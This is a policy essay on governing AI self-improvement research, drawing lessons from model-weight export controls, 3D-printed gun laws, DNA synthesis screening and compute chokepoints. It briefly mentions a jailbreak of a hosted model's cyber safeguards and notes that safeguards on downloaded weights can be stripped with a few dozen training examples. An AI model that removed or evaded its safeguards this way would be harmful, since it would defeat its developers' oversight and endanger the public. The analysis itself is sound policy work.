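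The US government's first broad export control on model weights followed the same division between companies and the public. In January 2025, as part of a wider AI export framework, the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could already download. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* links this exemption to the backlash against a Californian bill that would have regulated open models, and argues that open models would spread despite a control. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, says that the few controls on AI software all concerned closed models, and that agencies had avoided wider controls because these would be ineffective.

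The government then used older powers against a single company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it would need a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

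Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could find too. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said they had never raised this.

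Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says that Anthropic had promised to let federal officials test future frontier models before release.

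The order worked within hours because the models' weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and customers use the models over the internet. When the company cuts off access, every customer loses the model at once, including those who would have ignored the order. The government needed to persuade only Anthropic, which had staff, assets and a planned stock market listing to protect.

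None of this applies to a model that people have downloaded. The weights are on the user's own computer, and running them requires no contact with the developer. Officials could order the developer to remove its download page, but they would then have to find everyone with a copy, many of them abroad. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that ordinary computers can run compressed versions of some of them. He argues that restrictions may push people from monitored services to unmonitored private copies.

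Safeguards are also much weaker on a downloaded model. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, using a few dozen training examples. The June order responded to a possible way around safeguards on a hosted model. The company could still monitor and fix that model, but a company can't fix copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

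Such an order, like a licence for the strongest models, would affect AI self-improvement projects that use a hosted model but not those that use open weights. It would be especially awkward for universities, since many doctoral students in American laboratories are foreign nationals. But even a researcher who depended on Fable 5 could have kept working that evening with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

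The legal basis for such an order is uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote access to software as an export, provided that no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the order after 18 days, so a court may never rule on the question.

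### Are model weights speech?

Banning the publication of open weights before anyone downloads them would avoid having to recall copies. In the United States, a ban would also raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects model weights, as Bernstein and Junger asked about source code. No court seems to have decided this.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that model weights generally are not protected speech. The courts protected source code because people read it, whereas even an expert can't understand a model's billions of weights by looking at them. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. He admits that one can learn from studying weights, but cites another law professor, Orin Kerr, who replied to a similar argument that one can also learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, and that if this made padlocks speech, almost everything would be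 speech.

The other side's best answer is that scientists share a lot of information that nobody can read unaided. A person can learn very little by looking at the raw output of a telescope or a DNA sequencer, but a ban on publishing it would plainly interfere with science. Researchers likewise use software to study model weights and find out how a model represents ideas or why it makes mistakes. On this view, weights resemble Junger's musical score, and the software is just how specialists read them. A group of civil society organisations and academics warned the Commerce Department in 2024 that controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

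Rozenshtein addresses the comparison with scientific data, arguing that weights are still mainly used to run the model. That seems right for most people who download a model, but less so for a university group that publishes a small one for others to examine. A court might therefore treat the two cases differently. The outcome may also depend on how judges apply a 2026 appeal ruling on functional code, which came from a case about 3D-printed guns.

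A ruling that model weights are speech would not guarantee a right to publish them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Even a true prior restraint can survive for a time if the danger looks grave enough. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine from explaining how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. He relied on a statute that specifically restricted information about nuclear weapons, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An AI rule would be easier to defend if it rested on a statute of that kind rather than a letter from the Commerce Secretary, but someone else could still undermine it by publishing the information first.

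Much AI self-improvement research doesn't depend on whether weights are protected as speech, because people share it as source code, as with autoresearch and Zhang and colleagues' agent. Rozenshtein himself distinguishes weights from the research and readable source code behind them. If the United States carried out the draft treaty's restrictions by requiring permission to publish such code, it would be reviving the legal dispute it abandoned with Bernstein, over material that courts have been more willing to protect than weights.

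## Restricting design files and the machines that use them: 3D-printed firearms

In 2013 the State Department applied export rules it had once used for encryption to the design files for a plastic pistol. Defense Distributed, a Texas group that Cody Wilson had co-founded a year earlier, published the files that May for the Liberator, a pistol that people could 3D-print. The gun fired one shot at a time and broke after a few, according to *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by the gun control group Everytown.

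Within days the department sent Wilson a letter ordering him to take the files down. It classed them as technical data about weapons, so posting them where foreigners could read them counted as an export (von Sohsten, *Is Code Protected Speech?*). Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, *Forbes* reported at the time, and copies soon appeared elsewhere.

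### The legal fight over the files

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the need for approval before publishing was a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let the group post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that files published by mistake could not be recalled, whereas a mistaken refusal would harm the group's rights only temporarily. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge thought the government was using the phrase "national security" to suppress lawful, unclassified information. The majority's argument is strongest for files that nobody has seen, but the Liberator's had been circulating for three years.

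In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files. A State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had recommended settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

A group of states then sued to stop the settlement from taking effect. On 31 July 2018 a federal judge in Seattle temporarily blocked it, and in August he extended the block. In November 2019 he ruled that the government had changed its rules unlawfully. Two months later the Trump administration announced that it would transfer most ordinary firearms, and the files for making them, from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The judge blocked the transfer of the files, but in April 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review the transfer.

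The Commerce Department has controlled the files since then. It requires a licence before anyone posts machine-ready code online for making a gun or its frame or receiver, the central part that US law treats as the gun itself. Eight years after the first letter, people could still find the files despite this requirement.

New Jersey had also threatened Defense Distributed in July 2018. The company took its files off its website and spent several months mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence. The company began distributing files online again in 2020, but it now screens customers and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

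Wilson founded the group to make gun regulation irrelevant, yet he obeyed the State Department in 2013 and his company obeyed New Jersey in 2018. Officials could sue or prosecute a named man with a business, but not the anonymous people who reposted his files.

### When code counts as speech

On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment covers only some code. Anyone claiming its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, and "purely functional code" gets no protection.

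The company relied partly on Junger's encryption case, in which another court had compared code to a musical score. Krause rejected the comparison because playing music always expresses something, while code can make a machine do a job without expressing anything. She thought code was closer to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they contain plenty of information.

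Judges in the Third Circuit must now consider five factors:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
2. how people use it in context
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
5. what it communicates, if anything

The court did not apply these factors to the gun files. Defense Distributed had listed its file formats and claimed that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but it had not explained what the files did or how people used them. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add these details, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the files were speech, and von Sohsten says no other federal court has settled the question.

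The company also argued that the New Jersey law was too vague, because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The court disagreed. The law covers only digital models and similar instructions, and a jury can decide whether a particular file would work. A ban on AI code that "dramatically" cuts the computing needed, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would be harder to defend, because a jury could measure the cut but would have no standard for deciding whether it was dramatic.

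On 10 August 2026 the company petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only when there are further signs of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

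For AI, the answer would depend on what people do with the code. A university group that posts a training script alongside a paper is probably covered, since other researchers read the script to learn the method. Code that an agent writes for itself and runs immediately probably isn't, because no person wrote it or will read it. Autoresearch is in between, because Karpathy wrote instructions and code that people can learn from, but many who copied it presumably just wanted to run it.

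So a rule against running a self-improving agent raises much less of a speech problem than a rule against posting one. Even a rule against posting might survive, because courts that have treated code as speech have still let governments regulate what the code does, as in the DVD case. A hobbyist in Ohio might also have a stronger right to publish the same script than one in New Jersey, because the Third Circuit's test doesn't bind courts in Ohio, where the Junger ruling protects source code more broadly.

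### The state laws of 2026

Guns without serial numbers are often called ghost guns because police can't trace them through sales records. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that six states tightened their rules on such guns in the first half of 2026. California passed its law in September. The laws target gun making, design files or printers.

| State | Making or owning guns | Files | Printers |
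| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine (January) | Privately made guns need serial numbers, and nobody may sell a gun without one | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Washington (March) | Bans making certain guns with 3D printers or computer-controlled milling machines | Restricts files for making them | Nothing new |
| Virginia (April) | Bans making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers | Nothing new | Nothing new |
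| Colorado (May) | Bans printing guns, unfinished parts, large magazines and rapid-fire devices | Possession not the target | Nothing new |
| New York (May) | Felony to make a ghost gun or its major parts | Felony to sell or distribute gun-printing code without the required licences | Must block gun designs, if feasible; $5,000 per product |
| New Jersey (2026) | Earlier law bans unlicensed printing | Bans unlicensed people from possessing the files | Nothing new |
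| California (September) | Earlier law bans unlicensed printing | Earlier law allows civil suits over distribution | Must block gun designs, if a standard shows this is feasible; no penalty stated |

A ban on making guns is the easiest of the three to justify, because it applies to the person who makes the weapon. However, police usually learn of a home-made gun only after finding it. Colorado's bill initially raised fears that possessing a file could become a crime, but Thubron says in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* that the enacted version focuses on knowingly producing guns and parts.

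These bans have their own constitutional problem, since some judges think the Second Amendment protects making guns at home. In September 2026 a federal judge struck down Delaware's ban on unfinished frames and receivers, and the state has asked her to reconsider, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*.

Bans on gun files also cover people who never make a gun. Barros Farrar notes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that New York's felony could apply to journalists and to researchers who study such guns. An AI rule that criminalised sharing the code of a dangerous agent could also apply to safety researchers unless it exempted them. California's new law has a narrow exemption of this kind for people who share gun files solely to develop and test blocking software.

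A state also has trouble enforcing a ban on files against publishers elsewhere. Early in 2026 California sued two such publishers, apparently seeking millions of dollars in penalties. Alexander Holladay, a designer in Florida, and several others then sued California in a Florida federal court, according to *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), an article on the pro-gun news site AmmoLand. They argue that California is punishing speech in Florida. They describe his files as digital sculptures full of jokes and political satire, including one that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. The Third Circuit found that Defense Distributed's complaint lacked this kind of detail.

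Holladay says he has stopped publishing new designs because he fears liability. If so, California's law has affected a publisher on the other side of the country.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California want 3D printers to enforce the restrictions. Normally a user downloads or draws a digital model, and a program called a slicer divides it into layers and writes the instructions that the printer follows. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes two possible checks. The printer's built-in software could examine every set of instructions before printing, or the printer could accept instructions only from an approved slicer that had already examined the model.

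In either case, the software looks for designs that would produce a gun. In New York it will compare each design with a database of known gun parts and block any that are similar enough. The June version of California's bill would also have required the software to recognise modified copies of known files and to receive regular updates.

Critics say an object's shape is a poor guide to what it is for. Barros Farrar points out that many gun parts look like pipes or hooks. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model hand drill, which somewhat resembles a gun. A strict filter would block the drill, while a loose one would let some gun parts through. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Senate committee that people could also change a design enough to avoid a match. It added that printers don't have the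 hardware to run the check, so manufacturers would have to scan everybody's designs on their own servers.

The sponsors reply that the technology already exists. Moms Demand Action's *California Assembly Passes Landmark Bill* (2026) adds that responsibility should lie "upstream", with manufacturers. The California Police Chiefs Association would rather stop a gun from being made than investigate after somebody has used it. Supporters also expect the inconvenience to discourage most would-be gunmakers, even if determined ones find a way round it.

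The argument about inconvenience is reasonable, because a filter can be useful without stopping experts. But it does not address the complaint about innocent designs. The claim that the technology is ready also looks premature, because the Senate committee's staff could not find any performance standard for such software. The legislature seems to have shared some of these doubts, since it made the final requirement depend on proof that blocking is feasible.

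New York's law bans the sale of 3D printers without blocking software, starting one year after the state issues its standards, according to the Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* gives officials 90 days to convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend those standards. Stevenson, in *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, expects nothing to take effect before about 2029, and if the experts find that blocking doesn't work, the ban may never take effect. EFF complains that the law doesn't require peer review of the group's work, and that companies hoping to profit from the rule could fill the group.

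Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's bill on 26 September 2026, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) confirms. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), sets out this sequence:

1. From 1 July 2027 at the latest, the state's justice department checks every three months whether ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, has published one for blocking technology.
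2. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements.
3. One year after that, nobody may sell a printer in California that doesn't meet them, except printers used only for making film and theatre props.
4. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

The Senate committee's staff had heard that ASTM would not publish until a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, if the department took its full two years, the sales ban would begin around 2031.

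The legislature also removed most of the penalties. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) reports that earlier versions had fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The June version would also have made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. Some summaries still mention that crime, but the enacted text includes neither the crime nor any fine, so California would presumably have to enforce the sales ban through its general business laws.

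### Federal rules on kits and unfinished parts

Most ghost guns in the 2010s came from kits rather than 3D printers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires serial numbers on factory-made guns and background checks on people who buy from dealers, but only for items that count as a "firearm". Companies sold kits with a nearly finished frame or receiver and argued that these were not yet firearms. A buyer could finish the gun at home without a background check or a serial number.

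In April 2022 ATF, the federal firearms agency, closed most of this gap. Its new rule defined firearms to include kits that "may readily be completed" into a working gun, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Found a Gun It Doesn’t Like*. The rule also covered many unfinished frames and receivers, and required dealers to put serial numbers on any privately made guns they took into stock. It still allowed people who may legally own a gun to make one for themselves, with a printer or otherwise.

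Gun owners and advocacy groups sued, arguing that ATF had gone beyond the 1968 law. In 2023 the Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule while the case continued, and in March 2025 it upheld the rule by 7 votes to 2. The Court decided only whether the law allowed ATF to make such a rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that future cases might raise "other and more difficult questions", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*.

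Defense Distributed brought one of those cases. On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas held that two parts of the rule were unconstitutional. He found that they burdened a Second Amendment right to make and repair guns for personal use, and that words such as "readily" were too vague to tell people when an unfinished part became a firearm.

Some headlines exaggerated the result. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*, explains that the order protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and its members, and only for certain named products. The rule still applies to everyone else, and state laws are unaffected. But Schwaar points out that New York wants software to distinguish gun parts from ordinary objects, when O'Connor thought a similar distinction in the federal rule was too unclear for people to follow.

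### Which rules changed anything

The best figures come from California and count ghost guns recovered in connection with suspected crimes. Police recovered three in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when ghost guns made up 18.5% of all crime guns reported. The number fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023, and the last quarter of 2023 had the fewest since early 2020.

This fits the kit rules fairly well, although recoveries peaked in late 2021 or early 2022, before the rules could have had much effect. The federal rule took effect in August 2022, and California passed a law that year subjecting unfinished frames and receivers to the same rules as complete guns. Gun violence had also risen sharply across the country during the pandemic, so some of the later fall may reflect fewer shootings and police recovering fewer guns of all kinds. The ghost gun share of crime guns would be better evidence than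 the total, if California published it quarterly.

Printed guns, by contrast, appear to have become more common. Everytown says that pressure on kit sellers greatly reduced the supply of kits while more people began printing frames. By its count, recoveries of printed guns in 20 cities rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. However, the group campaigns for rules on printers, and the increase is probably from a small starting number. Police may also have become better at recognising printed guns. Still, some people probably switched from kits to printers.

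National totals can't show how many people switched. ATF traced about 92,700 suspected home-made guns that police had recovered between 2017 and 2023, and linked them to 1,692 homicide-related offences, but it counted kit guns and printed guns together. The two types also overlap, because most printed guns in the United States have a printed frame and factory-made parts.

There is little sign that restricting files reduced their supply. A 2023 study that Everytown cites found more than 1,000 gun designs in 2,100 places online. Publication had sped up in 2019, soon after New Jersey banned distribution, and surged in 2021 and 2022. New Jersey might still have fewer printed guns than it would without the law, but nobody seems to have compared it with similar states. The printer rules have not yet taken effect.

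The kit rules are therefore the most likely to have changed something. They applied to companies that depended on shipping a physical product, whereas the files could spread without a seller. Even so, the rules may have succeeded partly by moving people from kits to printers.

Prohibited jobs would be even harder for an AI chip or program to recognise than gun parts are for a printer. A gun part's shape can be compared with a library of known designs, but a self-improvement experiment and a spam filter use much the same arithmetic. Monitoring might show how much computing a chip had done, but not what it was for. A hosted model could read requests and refuse them, but many steps in a project like Fu and colleagues' look like ordinary programming, and people can remove the refusals from a model with open weights. The printer laws restrict sales and don't apply to existing owners, so a similar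 law for AI chips would miss every graphics card already sold. California's law makes blocking compulsory only after a published standard has shown that it can work, and that condition is the part of the law most worth copying.

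## Finding a physical point of control: laboratory biology and software compared

New York and California want to enforce their gun laws through 3D printers because nobody can print a gun without one. The printer is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, place or material that the work requires and a regulator can watch or close. Laboratory biology has several chokepoints, though some are weakening. AI self-improvement work has them mainly in large projects, which hobbyists don't run.

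### What a biology laboratory needs

Somebody who wants to modify a dangerous microbe needs six kinds of thing, and American rules cover them unevenly.

| Input | Who could refuse it | Main US rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples of the microbe | Laboratories and collections that hold it | The select agent programme controls possession, use and transfer of listed agents, whoever pays |
| Synthetic DNA | The company that makes it | Federally funded buyers will have to use certified suppliers |
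| Reagents, such as enzymes and growth media | Suppliers | Apparently no general rule for ordinary ones |
| Equipment | Manufacturers and dealers | New rules for DNA-making machines that federally funded buyers order, and little else |
| A contained room | The institution that owns it | NIH's guidelines where the institution has a grant, and a few local ordinances |
| Skilled hands | Employers and supervisors | No general licence |

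Controlling samples is less useful if a laboratory can have the genetic material made to order. Biosecurity specialists therefore focus heavily on the companies that make DNA.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence as text, and the company ships back the molecule. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this step a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. The step also suits screening because the company has to read the order to fill it.

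Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the check from the point of view of someone who runs a DNA company. The company screens orders for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common procedure written by an industry group, but Gammack calls the system "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

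The government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, and for years it was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how officials revised the guidance in 2023 and the Biden administration then made it a condition of funding. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, the condition covered both synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it.

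The May 2025 executive order that paused gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking the White House whether a replacement existed. One came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late and three weeks after suppliers were supposed to start catching dangerous sequences by their function.

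The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, summarises the new policy in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and works like this:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, decides which sequences are of concern, sets standards and tests both the screening software and the suppliers.
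2. A supplier that wants certification runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through approved software. It also verifies its customers, reports suspicious orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. Researchers with federal life sciences funding buy only from certified suppliers.
4. A researcher who breaks the rule faces much the same penalties as under the July gain-of-function policy, including a possible loss of federal funding for up to five years.

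Like the July policy, this one doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and uncovered customers may well screen everybody, because running two systems is a nuisance, but nothing requires it to. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Reactions to the policy were mostly favourable, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford thought replacing voluntary screening with verified screening was real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped suppliers would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States.

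It is hard to say how well screening works today. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have found weaknesses in it and large differences between suppliers. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Both figures are presumably lower now. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. That makes sense, because a public ranking would show malicious buyers where to order, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the policy works.

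Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers across the country. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a similar bill. American DNA manufacturers support mandatory screening, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who signed an open letter that June (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

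A national law might also have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if foreign suppliers had to screen to sell to Americans, many might adopt screening without a treaty. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. The risk is real here because the companies asking for regulation would benefit from a rule that raised their cheaper competitors' costs.

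### Where biology is losing its chokepoints

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company needs to see the order. The November policy therefore requires the machine to run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from some limited offline use. But Gronvall notes that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to. Laboratories could keep using old machines for years, just as owners of existing 3D printers can under the new state laws.

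AI protein design is weakening sequence screening. Most screening looks for similarity to known hazards, and AI can design proteins that work like those hazards but have different sequences. In October 2025, researchers reported that some redesigned proteins could get past the screening software in computer tests. They didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies had issued fixes before the study came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The control still works, but someone has to pay for continual updates.

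The need for practical laboratory skill has held up better as a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it helped them get slightly further with the intermediate steps. In a separate study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers think the practical barrier is overstated, and the models in the laboratory study are now old. Automation could also lower the barrier. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. According to the Hindustan Times, the laboratory still needed people to keep it running.

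### What an AI experiment needs

AI self-improvement work also has six main inputs, some of which have a rough equivalent in biology.

| Input | Rough equivalent in biology | Who could refuse it | What they can see | What a hobbyist can do without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Equipment | Manufacturers and dealers | The sale | Use a gaming card she already owns |
| Rented computing | A contained room | Cloud providers | The account, the number of chips and the hours | Run smaller experiments at home |
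| Access to a hosted model | None | The model's developer | Every request and reply | Switch to a model with open weights |
| Downloaded weights | Samples | The website that offers them | The download | Get a copy from someone else |
| Data | Reagents | Websites and publishers | The download, at most | Use free collections that others have already copied |
| Skill | Skilled hands | Employers and teachers | Very little | Ask an AI model |

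AI chips look like the best chokepoint. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. He wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards rented computing, so that officials can find the hardware. New chips could also carry a mechanism that reports their location, and stop working if the mechanism is switched off.

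These measures would do little about hardware that people already own. Monitoring what a chip is doing is harder still. Barnett wants systems that can distinguish training a model from running one without exposing everything else on the chip, but admits that existing work has not got much beyond prototypes. Such a system would be much easier to install in a data centre whose owner had agreed to it than on a computer in someone's home.

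Cloud providers could check more people at lower cost. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity checks on buyers of computing, modelled on banks' "know your customer" rules, and a global register of chips. Neither measure is in force, and some of the paper's authors belong to groups campaigning for a pause in AI development.

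An identity check would tell officials who made a large or unusual purchase, but much less about the work. A DNA supplier has to read the sequence to make the molecule, whereas a cloud provider can run a program without knowing what it is for. A student testing a new training method on eight chips might look the same as a small company fine-tuning a customer service model. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect its customers' files, and many customers would object. Providers would also face Gammack's problem, because one that asked no questions could win customers from those that did.

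The developer of a hosted model is closer to a DNA supplier, since its computers have to process each request. It could watch for agents that rewrite their own code, ask the customer for an explanation, and close the account if the answer was unsatisfactory. It could also require a hobby licence for access, much as rocket dealers check certificates. But a hobbyist who objected could download an open-weight model for free and use it without the developer seeing, whereas a DIY biologist turned away by a supplier has no free substitute to download.

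### How much computing a new idea takes

A chokepoint on computing is useful only if the work needs a noticeable amount of it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) set out to measure how much it needs. He started with two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, because their developers had published a lot of detail about the training. He also looked at the three earlier models that these two were based on.

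Barnett found 36 innovations that the developers had used in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He left out methods they had not adopted, however famous. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the FLOP used to train every model in that paper, including those trained only for comparison. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also worked out the capacity of the hardware. In the examples below, an H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.

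| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces that a model can process | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model within a workable range | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.5 |
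| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s, and about half with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts that FLOP limit at around 10<sup>21</sup>. A quarter of the innovations used negligible FLOP. The two halves are not identical, because an innovation such as ZeRO, a way of using many chips together, needed a lot of chips at once but very few FLOP.

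An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a real training job might use 40% of that. Eight of them would then do 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second and take 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days, to reach 10<sup>21</sup>. (The draft treaty assumes that chips work more than twice as fast as this, which would cut the time to about a day and a half.)

At 40% use, that comes to 694 chip-hours, so each dollar a cloud provider charges per chip-hour adds about $700 to the bill. The price would have to reach nearly $32 per chip-hour for the bill to match the $22,000 that Fu and colleagues give for an older kind of agent search. Buying eight H100s, by contrast, would cost about $250,000 at the 2025 price. Renting therefore brings this work within reach of a small group, and an identity check at the point of rental could catch it.

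The draft treaty would let this experiment go ahead unmonitored, because the experiment stays under the limits on both chips and FLOP. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as legal frameworks. He co-wrote the treaty and favours limits on computing, so the first conclusion goes against his interest, but it also supports the treaty's case for restricting research as well as computing.

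### Why half may be too high or too low

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the published papers. Researchers usually try many things that fail, and they don't report most of them. If a group used nine times as much computing on failures as on the final paper, the 3.6 days would become 36 and the bill would grow tenfold. He also left out the earlier research each paper built on and any later work that tested the method on larger models.

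However, the researchers weren't trying to save computing power. With a strict limit, they might have trained smaller models, stopped bad experiments sooner or run the same chips for longer. The figures therefore don't establish the minimum that an innovation requires. It is also unclear how well they apply to companies' secret methods or to later stages of training, which the study did not cover.

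Scale raises a more serious doubt. Scher reports that people in the industry often see ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on how much computing was used to train the model. A hobbyist might discover such a method on one graphics card but have no way of knowing it was valuable. Somebody with many more chips would have to test it, and that person would be much easier to find.

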